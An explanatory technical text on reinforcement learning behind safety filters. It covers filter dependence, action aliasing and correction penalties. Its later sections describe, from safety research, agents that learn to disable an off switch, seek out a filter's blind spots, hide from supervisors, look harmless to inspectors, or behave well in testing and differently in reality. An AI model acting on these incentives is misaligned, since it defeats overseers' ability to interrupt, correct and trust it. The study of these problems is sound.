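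The researchers also report that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO than with SAC. This is difficult to judge from the docking tasks, because no group of SAC agents succeeded in more than about 11 per cent of runs, so their success rates had little room to fall. The task designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind. However, total reward fell steeply for many SAC agents when the filter was turned off, in one group from 0.5 to −49.

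### Punishing violations without a filter

Overall, the second training method, which used no filter and penalized every violation, did best. In 2D docking, these PPO agents succeeded in 91 per cent of runs with the filter (the switch with a simulated safe set) and 93 per cent without it. In 3D, they succeeded in 79 to 89 per cent of unfiltered runs, depending on the group. They broke a limit on about one step per run.

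These agents experienced the consequences of going too fast, and their penalty for each violation was at least a hundred times what the penalized agents behind a filter lost for each intervention. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the filter from the effect of a larger penalty. It also favours agents that need no filter, because Hamilton and colleagues ranked the training methods by performance with the filter off. Training without a filter requires real violations, which are acceptable in a simulator but not on a spacecraft. Where training has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with an intervention penalty.

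With PPO, recording the executed action gave the worst results. Agents trained this way docked in at most 3 per cent of runs. On the pendulum, they completed all 200 steps when the filter was on, correcting them about 28 times per run, but lasted only 65 steps on average without it. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the interventions kept the agents from exploring alternatives.

### Limits of the study

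The tasks are small. The pendulum has two state variables and the 3D docking problem has six, and the policies are networks with two layers of 64 units. The researchers used three environments because they knew of no others that came with a suitable filter. They left sensor noise and changes in the environment for future work.

The filters and the scoring also seem to have applied slightly different limits. The unpenalized 3D agents averaged a total reward of −33 with the filter on, and only the speeding deduction is large enough to produce such a score. The craft must have exceeded the scored speed limit on many steps while the filter was running, although perhaps only slightly. In 3D docking, the smallest-correction filter with a simulated safe set intervened on practically every step. Agents trained without a filter and with penalties for violations docked in 80 per cent of their unfiltered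 runs, but in only 3 per cent with this filter on. A difference between filtered and unfiltered runs can therefore result from a bad filter as well as from an agent's dependence on the filter.

### Newer evidence

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computation and communication, so they earn more reward, but an unstable machine can fall over before the next command. A filter predicts the state at the end of the interval. If the predicted tilt is too large, a fallback controller takes over, using the shortest interval, and the agent loses 100 points.

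In one experiment, new policies were trained without the filter and its penalty. Average intervals fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed further from their targets. This shows that the filter and its penalty together helped the agents learn. The experiment did not test whether agents come to depend on the filter, which would require switching it off for agents that had trained with it.

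A second experiment kept the filter but took away the agent's control over timing. With the pendulum's interval fixed at 0.40 seconds, the filter intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps. The fallback controller was then in control most of the time, and the average interval dropped to 0.118 seconds. An agent free to choose its timing averaged 0.396 seconds without any interventions. The agent with fixed timing relied on the filter even though every intervention was heavily penalized, probably because it had no good alternative. Haroon and colleagues' fallback controller could not keep the pendulum upright at nearly the same fixed interval either. A penalty can therefore discourage needless reliance on a filter, but it cannot give the agent an ability it lacks. The high intervention rate comes from one seed and one machine. With the interval fixed, the filter never intervened on the cart, and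 it intervened on only 0.8 per cent of steps on the quadrotor.

The same study shows that a policy can come to rely on the filter after training. A pendulum policy that never triggered the filter under normal conditions triggered it on 30 per cent of steps when the researchers reduced the pendulum's mass by 30 per cent. In another test, a constant push equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque raised the intervention rate from almost zero to 88.5 per cent. The filter prevented a fall in every run. A designer who tested the policy only under normal conditions would have concluded that it did not need a filter. Training with a range of masses removed the interventions at the lower mass.

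Filtering during training can also produce policies that work without a filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a control barrier function filter during training with a reward term for safe behaviour. With the resulting policies, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. This is consistent with the docking results, where, when run without the filter, agents did better if their reward had contained some information about safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it, and describes a separate approach in which the learning signal includes the size of the filter's corrections or the remaining safety margin.

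### When dependence is dangerous

Dependence on the filter does no harm as long as the filter stays on and is correct. The policy and the filter then work as one system, so it makes sense to train the policy with the filter on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that doing so improved the filtered system's final performance and reduced chattering. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, and Oh and colleagues argue that a perfect filter kept in place does not reduce performance in the long run. In 2D docking, the unpenalized agents that used the switch with a simulated safe set docked about as often with the filter on as the agents that had learned to obey the limit by themselves. They also needed fewer steps, 483 compared with 709.

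The danger arises when the filter is missing. Designers sometimes make a system turn off on purpose, as with Auto GCAS, which switches itself off when a supporting subsystem fails. A pilot who normally flies safely can continue without it, but a docking agent can't if its success rate falls from 92 to 34 per cent without its filter. With a similar design, the agent would lose its filter just when another part of the spacecraft had failed.

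A filter that stays on but makes errors is also more dangerous with a dependent agent, because each intervention is a chance for a mistake. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, at random. The unpenalized 2D agents triggered it 137 times a run, so it would miss one in about every 73 runs. The agents that had trained without a filter and been penalized for violations triggered it 0.6 times a run, so it would miss one in about every 16,000 runs. These agents' own caution is their first safeguard and the filter is a backup, which leaves the dependent agents more exposed because they have only the filter.

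New conditions can make both problems worse at once. A lighter pendulum or a steady push makes the policy propose unsafe actions more often, and it also makes the filter's predictions less accurate if they still assume the old conditions. Tests with the filter on can miss the policy's growing reliance on it, because every run may still end safely. Logging the filter's interventions helps reveal this reliance, as does repeating the tests in simulation with the filter off, under the conditions the system may encounter.

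## What overriding an agent's actions does to its learning

The docking agents kept proposing to accelerate because the filter hid what those proposals would have caused. A filter can also hide how far a proposal was from being safe, because it can correct several different unsafe proposals to the same safe action. This is called action aliasing. Suppose the largest safe action in some state is 1. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction turns proposals of 1.5 and 5 both into 1. Both proposals then lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the learner cannot tell them apart by their results, and training does not move the policy back towards the safe range.

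Most learning algorithms for continuous actions estimate how the return, the sum of future rewards, would change if the action changed slightly, and they shift the policy in the direction that increases it. Suppose the policy proposes 5, and a filter replaces any proposal above 1 with 1. The reward for executing action $u$ is $-(u-0.6)^2$, which is highest at 0.6, a safe action. Without the filter, the slope of the reward at 5 is −8.8, which moves the policy downwards. With the filter, every proposal above 1 earns −0.16, so the slope at 5 is zero. The policy stays at 5, and the agent never finds 0.6.

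Random exploration helps only when the proposed actions are near the boundary. If the proposals average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one in six falls below 1, and the learner can find from these that smaller actions earn more. If they average 5 with the same standard deviation, practically none fall below 1.

When an action has several components, aliasing usually removes only part of the signal. Suppose the filter caps throttle at 1 and leaves steering alone. It changes a throttle of 5 to 1, but the reward still varies with steering, so the agent can keep learning to steer. The agent loses information only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe range, which here is throttle. If the filter also capped steering and both components exceeded their limits, the agent would lose information about both.

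### Two places for the filter

The effect on learning also depends on where designers put the filter, as Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, show. Their filter replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action, an operation called projection:

$$\Phi(x,u)=\arg\min_{\tilde u}\ \tfrac12\lVert \tilde u-u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,\tilde u)\le 0.$$

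Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the proposal, and an action $\tilde u$ is safe if $s(x,\tilde u)\le 0$. The safe actions must form a convex set, meaning that every action on the line between two safe actions is also safe. Otherwise a proposal could have two nearest safe actions, for example one on each side of an obstacle.

Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. If the agent proposes 5 and the filter replaces it with 1, the algorithm records the reward for 1 under 5. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates the return for each state and action, and adjust the policy along the critic's slope. The critic has no access to the filter's formula, so it must learn the filter's effect from the data. A perfect critic would be flat beyond the filter's boundary and would not push the policy back toward allowed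 actions. Markgraf and colleagues call this problem the flat-lining critic. An inaccurate critic can help, because its errors may leave some slope where the true slope is zero.

Alternatively, designers can build the filter into the policy as its last layer. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and the algorithm calculates the policy's slope through the filter with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta \pi^{\perp}(x)=\nabla_u\Phi(x,u)\,\nabla_\theta\pi(x),$$

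where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\pi$ is the raw proposal and $\pi^{\perp}$ the corrected one. The term $\nabla_u\Phi$ measures how far the executed action moves when the proposal moves. In the example it is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, since changing a proposal from 5 to 4.9 still leaves the executed action at 1. The algorithm therefore multiplies whatever the critic has learned by zero. This happens however good or bad the critic is, so aliasing does more harm here than when the filter is part of the environment.

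Markgraf and colleagues illustrated both problems by training a policy for 50 learning steps in a single state of a simulated quadrotor. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, it settled on proposing an unsafe action, which the filter corrected to a safe action that was not the best one. With the filter in the policy, it made no progress in the direction straight out of the safe set.

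Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or the policy, provided that every state considered has a safe action, the safe actions form a convex set, and every safe action is the filter's output for some proposal. The last condition always holds because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged. The proof uses the fact that the same raw policy leads to the same executed actions in either placement. If a policy with a built-in filter did better than the best agent with the filter in its environment, that agent could have done equally well by proposing the same safe actions, which contradicts its being the best. However, the theorem gives little indication of what an algorithm will find in practice, since algorithms rarely reach the optimum in continuous problems.

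The placement makes no difference, even during learning, for algorithms that draw their actions at random and train a critic to estimate the value of states only. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, both placements produce identical updates at every step. Their analysis excludes PPO and SAC, the algorithms in the docking study, because both modify the basic update.

### Restoring the signal

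The usual remedy is a correction penalty, a reward deduction that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. With the filter in the environment, the agent receives

$$\tilde r = r - w\,\lVert u-\Phi(x,u)\rVert^2,$$

where the weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $w=0.5$, a proposal of 1.5 loses 0.125 and a proposal of 5 loses 8. The slope at 5 is now −4, which moves the policy back towards the limit. A fixed penalty per intervention, like the one in the docking study, takes the same amount from both proposals and so leaves the ground between them flat. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with a proportional penalty often did better than agents with a fixed penalty or none.

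If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not solve the problem, because the algorithm still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Researchers have instead added the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss, as a term that Markgraf and colleagues call a per-sample loss. This term pulls unsafe proposals to the boundary of the safe set but no further, because its slope shrinks to zero there. It also ignores later consequences. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, an additional network that uses the raw proposal to estimate total future penalties. Its slope does not pass through the filter, and in their illustration it moved the policy into the interior of the safe set.

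They compared these options on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives mean returns for TD3, an algorithm whose policy proposes one action in each state. Returns closer to zero are better. The result for each remedy uses the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2.

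| Task | Filter in environment | With correction penalty | Filter in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, training with the filter in the policy went clearly worse on three tasks, where several runs failed to converge. The per-sample loss and the penalty critic each closed most or all of the gap. The penalty critic did better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy task, where safety and performance mostly align and the best action is often well inside the safe set. In navigation, the per-sample loss did better because the shortest route passes close to the obstacles and stopping at the boundary is the right choice.

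This comparison favours the remedies, because each had four chances to do well and the unmodified versions had one. The per-sample results for the energy task also need checking, since identical figures appear for a different algorithm and one set is probably a copying error. Building the filter into the policy took roughly 3.5 to 12.5 times as much computing time, so the simpler arrangement remains a reasonable default.

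The other algorithm, A2C, belongs to the family for which the placement makes no difference. Its results show that a penalty can help a lot when aliasing is severe. On the pendulum, the agent trained without a penalty triggered the filter 170 times per run and scored −177. The agent trained with a penalty weight of 0.5 triggered it about once every two runs and scored −25.

### Training a drone behind a predictive filter

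*Safety Filtering While Training*, by the team that had measured chattering on the Crazyflie, tested three changes to training. First, a predictive filter corrected the agent's actions during training as well as in flight. Second, the agent received a penalty for corrections, weighted by $\alpha$. Third, every episode began from a state that the filter could keep safe. The team drew random starting states until the filter could find a safe plan from one.

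The comparison policies trained with none of these changes. They lost a fixed amount of reward, $\beta$, for each step on which they broke a limit, so with $\beta=0$ their reward contained no information about the limits. All the policies used PPO and flew with the filter on in the main tests.

The team trained the policies in a simulation of the Crazyflie and then flew them on the real drone. The percentages in the table come from the simulated training, and the other two columns come from five real flights per method. The task was to fly a figure of eight extending 2 metres from the centre, but the filter had to keep the drone within 0.95 metres.

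| Training | Return (maximum 375) | Rate of change of commands (m/s) | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\beta=0$ | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Standard, $\beta=1$ | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| With filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| With filter, $\alpha=1$ | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| With filter, $\alpha=10$ | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

The strongest correction penalty gave the fewest violations, but the return peaked at the middle setting. Standard training with $\beta=1$ gave the smoothest commands and more than 90 per cent of the best improvement in return over $\beta=0$. Most of that improvement therefore came from giving the agent some information about the limits, which does not require a filter. The filter's clearest advantage was safety during training, since the $\beta=1$ policies broke a limit on one training step in seven. The paper's headline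 gains over $\beta=0$ come from different settings, with up to 20 per cent more return at $\alpha=1$ and up to 35 per cent smoother commands at $\alpha=10$.

Violations still occurred with the filter on because the team let it exceed the limits, with a penalty, when it found no plan that met them all. For the real flights, they also set the filter's error bound at 0.0515, below the largest recorded error of 0.1267, because they treated the largest errors as outliers. The filter was therefore approximate, and its formal guarantee did not cover the largest recorded errors.

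A separate simulated experiment, with a maximum return of 250, tested how the size of the penalty affects the policy. With the filter on, returns stayed between 202 and 214 whatever the size of the penalty. With the filter off, policies trained with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$ scored only 11 and 31, while those trained with $\alpha=10$ and $\alpha=100$ scored 211 and 202. For task performance, a strong enough penalty thus largely removed the dependence on the filter seen in the docking study. The filter was still necessary, because every policy broke the limits without it.

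Training with all three changes also passed a return of 200 in 40% as many simulated steps as standard training. But each step took about five times as long, so the total computing time roughly doubled. This is worthwhile on a real machine, where each step takes time and wears out parts, but not in a fast simulator.

### What a penalty costs

In theory, a correction penalty need not reduce performance. The agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the action the filter would have executed, so the best behaviour behind the filter remains the best with the penalty. This assumes that the agent controls its proposals exactly, but agents that explore choose them partly at random. Suppose the reward equals the executed action, the limit is 1, and the proposals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best mean for the proposals then depends on the weight of the squared penalty.

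| Weight $w$ | Best mean proposal | Proposals overridden | Average executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no upper limit | nearly all | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 71% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 29% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 6% | 0.68 |

A heavier penalty makes the agent stay further from the limit, which reduces interventions but also lowers its reward. An agent that learned to choose its actions less randomly would lose less reward.

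In the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, TD3 also became too cautious, although its final policy is deterministic. On the energy task with the filter in the environment, a penalty weight of 1 reduced interventions from 17 per run to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. A weight of 2 was the best of the four on the quadrotor, but on the pendulum it lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5, even though the unpenalized agent almost never triggered the filter there.

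A penalty can fail to reduce interventions. In the navigation task, A2C agents with a penalty weight of 1 triggered the filter 100 times per run, compared with 57 without a penalty, and their return fell from −19.5 to −50.2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the conflict between the task and safety, and to A2C already performing well there without a remedy.

The penalty also passes the filter's errors on to the policy. When the filter wrongly flags a harmless action, the agent loses reward and learns to avoid that action. The penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid dangerous actions that the filter misses, because it isn't applied to them.

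### Avoiding abrupt stops

When each intervention is an emergency stop, frequent interventions are a problem in themselves, because sudden braking is unpleasant for people nearby, strains the hardware and takes time to recover from. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) first tried a fixed penalty on a simulated robot that had to reach the right button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the agent triggered the shield. When the penalty was 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its performance collapsed.

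They therefore changed the shield's timing. In their system, each action lasts for several time steps, and at every step the shield checks that the robot can still stop safely. It can let a movement begin and then halt it abruptly partway through. Before a movement begins, their two remedies check that the robot can complete it and then stop safely. If the check fails, proactive replacement tries random actions and uses the first that passes, or a neutral action, such as no movement, if none does. Proactive projection looks for the furthest point on the straight line to the intended destination that the robot can reach without a collision. The original shield stays in place behind both, so the safety guarantee does not depend on them.

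One test used a simulated six-jointed arm that had to reach a target near a moving person. With the shield alone, emergency stops occurred on up to 7.5 per cent of the agent's steps at the start of training and 2.5 per cent after training. Replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25 per cent. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only a little. In the button task and other navigation tasks, replacement worked less well because the random search often found no acceptable action, while projection greatly reduced the stops in every task.

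Thumm and colleagues also tried an algorithm that adjusts the penalty during training to keep the number of interventions below a set limit. On the arm, the algorithm failed to find a policy that performed well with few stops, even after they searched exhaustively for good settings.

These figures count only emergency stops. Replacing or shortening a movement also overrides the agent, so the total number of overrides may not have fallen. Aliasing also remains, because projection can shorten many different proposals to the same movement, and replacement credits a proposal with the result of a random action. The remedies make overrides less severe but give the agent little reason to avoid them.

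### Later work

Corrections can also shrink without a penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a planner for a simulated drifting car. The planner proposed how sharply the car's path should bend, and a predictive filter adjusted the proposal. In the episodes they show, the filter made large adjustments early in training and much smaller ones later. The planner's average heading error was 41.7 per cent smaller, and its average distance from the path 26 per cent smaller, than those of a planner trained and tested without the filter. Training with the filter took 19 hours and 15 minutes, 15 per cent longer than without it. The reward already favoured staying close to the path, so task and safety largely agreed. The filter also balances closeness to the proposal against smoothness, so different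 proposals can still lead to different paths as long as no hard limit applies. This may have preserved some of the learning signal.

The drifting car's filter also failed under an untrained policy. It was supposed to keep the car within 1.5 metres of the path, but some early episodes ended because the car had strayed more than 5 metres despite heavy corrections. The filter's model assumes constant speed, sideways slip and rate of turn in its predictions, which is a poor approximation for a car losing control. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could remove the filter after enough training to save computing time, but they report no test of the trained planner without it.

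Several newer methods change the shape of the penalty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the distance between the proposed and filtered actions instead of its square, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the proposed action nears the boundary. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) adapts two penalties from *CBF-RL*. One levels off at a maximum of 1 as the correction grows, so very large corrections get nearly the same penalty. The other compensates by growing with how far the proposed action violates the filter's conditions. A third penalty applies when no action meets all the filter's limits and the filter has to relax them.

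Another approach trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrections. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) uses the safe actions that the system executed as training targets, and gives steps with large corrections up to six times the normal weight. A proposal of 5 then has a definite target of 1, which avoids the flat region. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between updates that improve task performance and updates that move the policy towards the corrected actions, so designers do not have to combine task and safety into one weighted score.

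Sometimes it is better for the learner not to respond to an override. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a controller that continually adapts to the difference between an aircraft's expected and actual motion. When the filter holds the aircraft back, this difference grows, and the controller compensates as if its model of the aircraft were wrong. Its adjustments grow to their maximum, which may make the aircraft less stable. The design prevents this by including the filter's corrections in the expected motion.

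There is also a case for leaving safety out of the task reward entirely. Oh and colleagues argue that with a perfect filter, the agent only has to learn the task. *FAITH* (2026) uses the same design with a learned filter, and relies on training with the filter active to adapt the policy to its interventions. How much such training helps seems to vary. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), simulated drones avoided the walls of a maze whether the filter was added during or after training. In one narrow bend, a drone given the filter only after training stopped short, while one trained with it kept enough forward acceleration to get through. With larger training budgets, however, the drones given the filter only after training reached their goals more often.

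## How the learning rule decides whether an agent adapts to being overridden

How an agent responds to being overridden depends on its learning rule, the formula that updates its estimates after each step. With the same filter and the same reward, one agent can learn to avoid overrides while another, trained with a different rule, learns to act as if nothing could override it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. A robot that learns from these averages will stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

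Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats this as one part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. To make an agent safely interruptible, Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. The learning algorithm then treats the interruption as if the agent had decided to stop.

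### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this idea to overrides of any kind. Their modified-action Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with one extra part, a function $\mathcal P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$. It gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$, which produces the proposals, the virtual policy. The empirical policy describes what the system actually does:

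$$\dot\pi(a\mid s)=\mathcal P_A(a\mid\pi,s).$$

The two are identical without overrides, but a safety filter makes them differ wherever it changes a proposed action. Because $\mathcal P_A$ depends on the whole policy, the model also covers a damaged motor that sometimes fails to carry out commands, or a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

Reinforcement learning has several standard definitions of the best policy. They are equivalent in an ordinary Markov decision process, so it doesn't matter which one an algorithm uses. Langlois and Everitt show that the definitions can lead to different policies when the system overrides some actions.

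### The update rules side by side

The most direct learning method is to try whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward. Evolution strategies do this by running many slightly different policies and moving towards the better ones. Each policy's total reward includes the effects of every override, so this method takes all of them into account.

Most algorithms instead learn a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the return from executing action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they update one entry:

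$$Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\,\bigl[R+\gamma\,T-Q(S,A)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ is the state, $A$ the executed action, $R$ the reward, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. $T$ estimates the value of what comes next, and the algorithms differ only in how they calculate it. The table applies each method to the warehouse robot, ignoring discounting. Once outside, the robot can carry a box, worth 1, or stop, worth 0. The human changes "carry" to "stop" half the time.

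| Method | What follows a step, $T$ | Value of going outside | Choice (sorting earns 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest value of any next action | 1 | Go outside |
| Virtual Sarsa | Value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy | 1 | Go outside |
| Empirical Sarsa | Value of the action executed next | 0.5 | Stay indoors |
| Evolution strategies | None; compares total rewards | 0.5 | Stay indoors |

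Q-learning ignores the human because nothing in its formula refers to overrides. Its estimates settle when they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q(s,a)=\mathcal R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr],$$

where $\mathcal R(s,a)$ is the reward for executing $a$ in $s$ and $s'$ is the next state. The function $\mathcal P_A$ does not appear, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides.

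Sarsa is named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. The original version learns from the action that actually comes next. Langlois and Everitt call this version empirical Sarsa when the system can override actions. Virtual Sarsa instead draws a new action from the agent's own policy and uses it only to calculate the update. Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed the same change under the name Safe Sarsa.

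Empirical Sarsa's values account for how the human is likely to override the robot later, so the robot stays indoors. But the robot chooses each action as though the system will certainly execute it, so if it finds itself outside, it proposes carrying a box, however often the human stops it.

### What the convergence proofs require

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge, with probability 1, to the correct values for the world without overrides. In their proof, the average error of each new estimate is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table, plus a term that goes to zero. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, for example as one divided by the number of visits, and virtual Sarsa must gradually stop exploring.

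Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they have none. Suppose an agent has three actions. The first ends the task with a reward of 2, and the second ends it with −2. The third earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the policy chooses it with probability 1, the system executes the second action instead. With $\gamma=0.9$, the third action is worth more than 2 when that probability is below 1, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the override takes effect and its value falls to $1-0.9\times2=-0.8$. The first action is then better, so no policy is consistent with its own values.

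All three results also require the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. In an ordinary environment, an agent can usually ensure this by occasionally choosing at random. This may not work behind a filter, which can replace the random actions too.

Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by letting interruptions fail occasionally. In one version of their scheme, an interruption on the $n$th visit to a state can fail with probability $1/\sqrt n$, which is 10 per cent after 100 visits and 1 per cent after 10,000. That may be acceptable when the interruption keeps a robot out of the rain, but a filter that prevents crashes cannot let one in a hundred happen. The theorems therefore do not cover safety filters, which are meant to block the same action every time.

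With such a filter, Q-learning can learn to seek out the filter's errors. Suppose a forbidden action would earn 10 anywhere in a room, and the filter always blocks it except in one corner, where it fails to recognize the action. Outside the corner, the action's learned value stays at its initial setting, say 0. Moving to the corner is worth 9 if it takes one step and $\gamma=0.9$, so the agent goes there. It behaves like an agent trained to exploit the filter, although its learning rule makes no reference to overrides. If the filter sometimes let the action through elsewhere, the agent would learn that the action is worth 10 everywhere. It would then propose the action wherever it stood and have no reason to move.

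Initial values can also cause the opposite problem. If every permitted action has a negative value and the blocked action still has its initial value of 0, the agent will keep proposing the blocked action.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which agents learned a game behind a shield and updated their values only for executed actions. With the shield removed, these agents scored worse and broke more safety rules than agents trained without one. In another version, the agents also received a negative reward for each action the shield blocked, which improved learning even though they never executed those actions. Such updates give the agent values for blocked actions but, like a correction penalty, do not cover unsafe actions that the shield misses.

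### Two ways to avoid overrides

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that an override can create. An agent with an adversarial state incentive gains by moving to states where overrides restrict it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive gains by shaping its policy so that the system overrides it less in the current state. For example, it might choose an action that narrowly avoids triggering a constraint, or learn a network that looks harmless to an inspector but isn't.

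| Method | Seeks states with fewer overrides | Shapes its policy to avoid overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | No | No |

The entries for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa depend on the exploration condition, as the example of the room shows.

Incentives to avoid overrides can be useful, even though they are called "adversarial". For example, a spacecraft might slow down early so that its filter never has to brake. Whether avoiding overrides is harmful depends on whether the agent can do so while still acting unsafely. An exact filter prevents this unless the agent can tamper with it. With an approximate filter, finding an unsafe action that the filter allows may be easier than learning to act safely, as it was for a game-playing agent trained behind a learned blocker.

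Langlois and Everitt derive the incentives from influence diagrams, which represent the variables in a decision as nodes and their causal effects as arrows. An algorithm has an incentive to respond to the override rule only if the rule affects a reward both through the choice of policy and by another path. If the two paths first meet before any later state, the agent can benefit from shaping its policy. If they first meet at or after a later state, it can benefit from changing which states it reaches.

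*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether this kind of analysis is reliable and names Langlois and Everitt's paper among those affected. Its example is a recommendation system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user. The diagram suggests that the system has no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But if the designers trained the model on past clicks, a change in how users react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the system's policy. The same diagram can thus support opposite conclusions. *Discovering Agents* concludes that such diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing the other variables do not depend on one another or on the agent's policy.

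This criticism weakens the classification of incentives more than it weakens the results about learning rules. Q-learning's equation contains no reference to overrides, whatever diagram accompanies it.

### An off switch and a flask of whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides the standard tests, a set of small grid environments that each isolate one safety problem. In the off-switch environment, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, for at most 100 steps. Its path leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

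In the whisky environment, the agent passes a flask on its way to a gold coin worth 50. Drinking the whisky earns 5, but from then on 90 per cent of the agent's actions are random, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. Here the designers want the agent to foresee that random actions will override its own if it drinks, and to avoid the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on slightly modified versions of the environments. They made the whisky grid smaller and, because random movement reduces reward only slightly on a small grid, they biased the random actions away from the goal.

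| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm passed one test and failed the other because the interruption and the whisky affect the learner in the same way, by replacing its chosen action with another. An algorithm that ignores these replacements leaves the switch alone but drinks the whisky, while one that accounts for them avoids the whisky but tampers with the switch. In a separate experiment, where a supervisor tested policies in simulation, only evolution strategies learned to behave well in the test and differently in reality.

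Each algorithm reached the same final policy in every run, but learning was not always stable. On the off-switch grid, agents with the usual shrinking learning rate were extremely slow to learn how bad permanent interruption was, so Langlois and Everitt used a fixed rate. With the fixed rate, some virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between the two strategies during training.

### Which action to record

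In the update rule above, $A$ is the executed action. Designers could instead have the agent record the action it proposed. Suppose the warehouse robot proposes carrying a box and the human shuts it down. If the robot records "stop, reward 0", carrying keeps its value of 1. If it records "carry, reward 0", the value of carrying falls to 0.5, and the robot stays indoors even with Q-learning.

Recording the proposal makes the filter part of the world that the agent learns about. Q-learning still finds the best policy, but for a world in which proposals sometimes lead to other actions, so it adapts to overrides as it would to a slippery floor. When Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, it ignored the off switch only after they changed their code to record the executed action instead of the proposed one.

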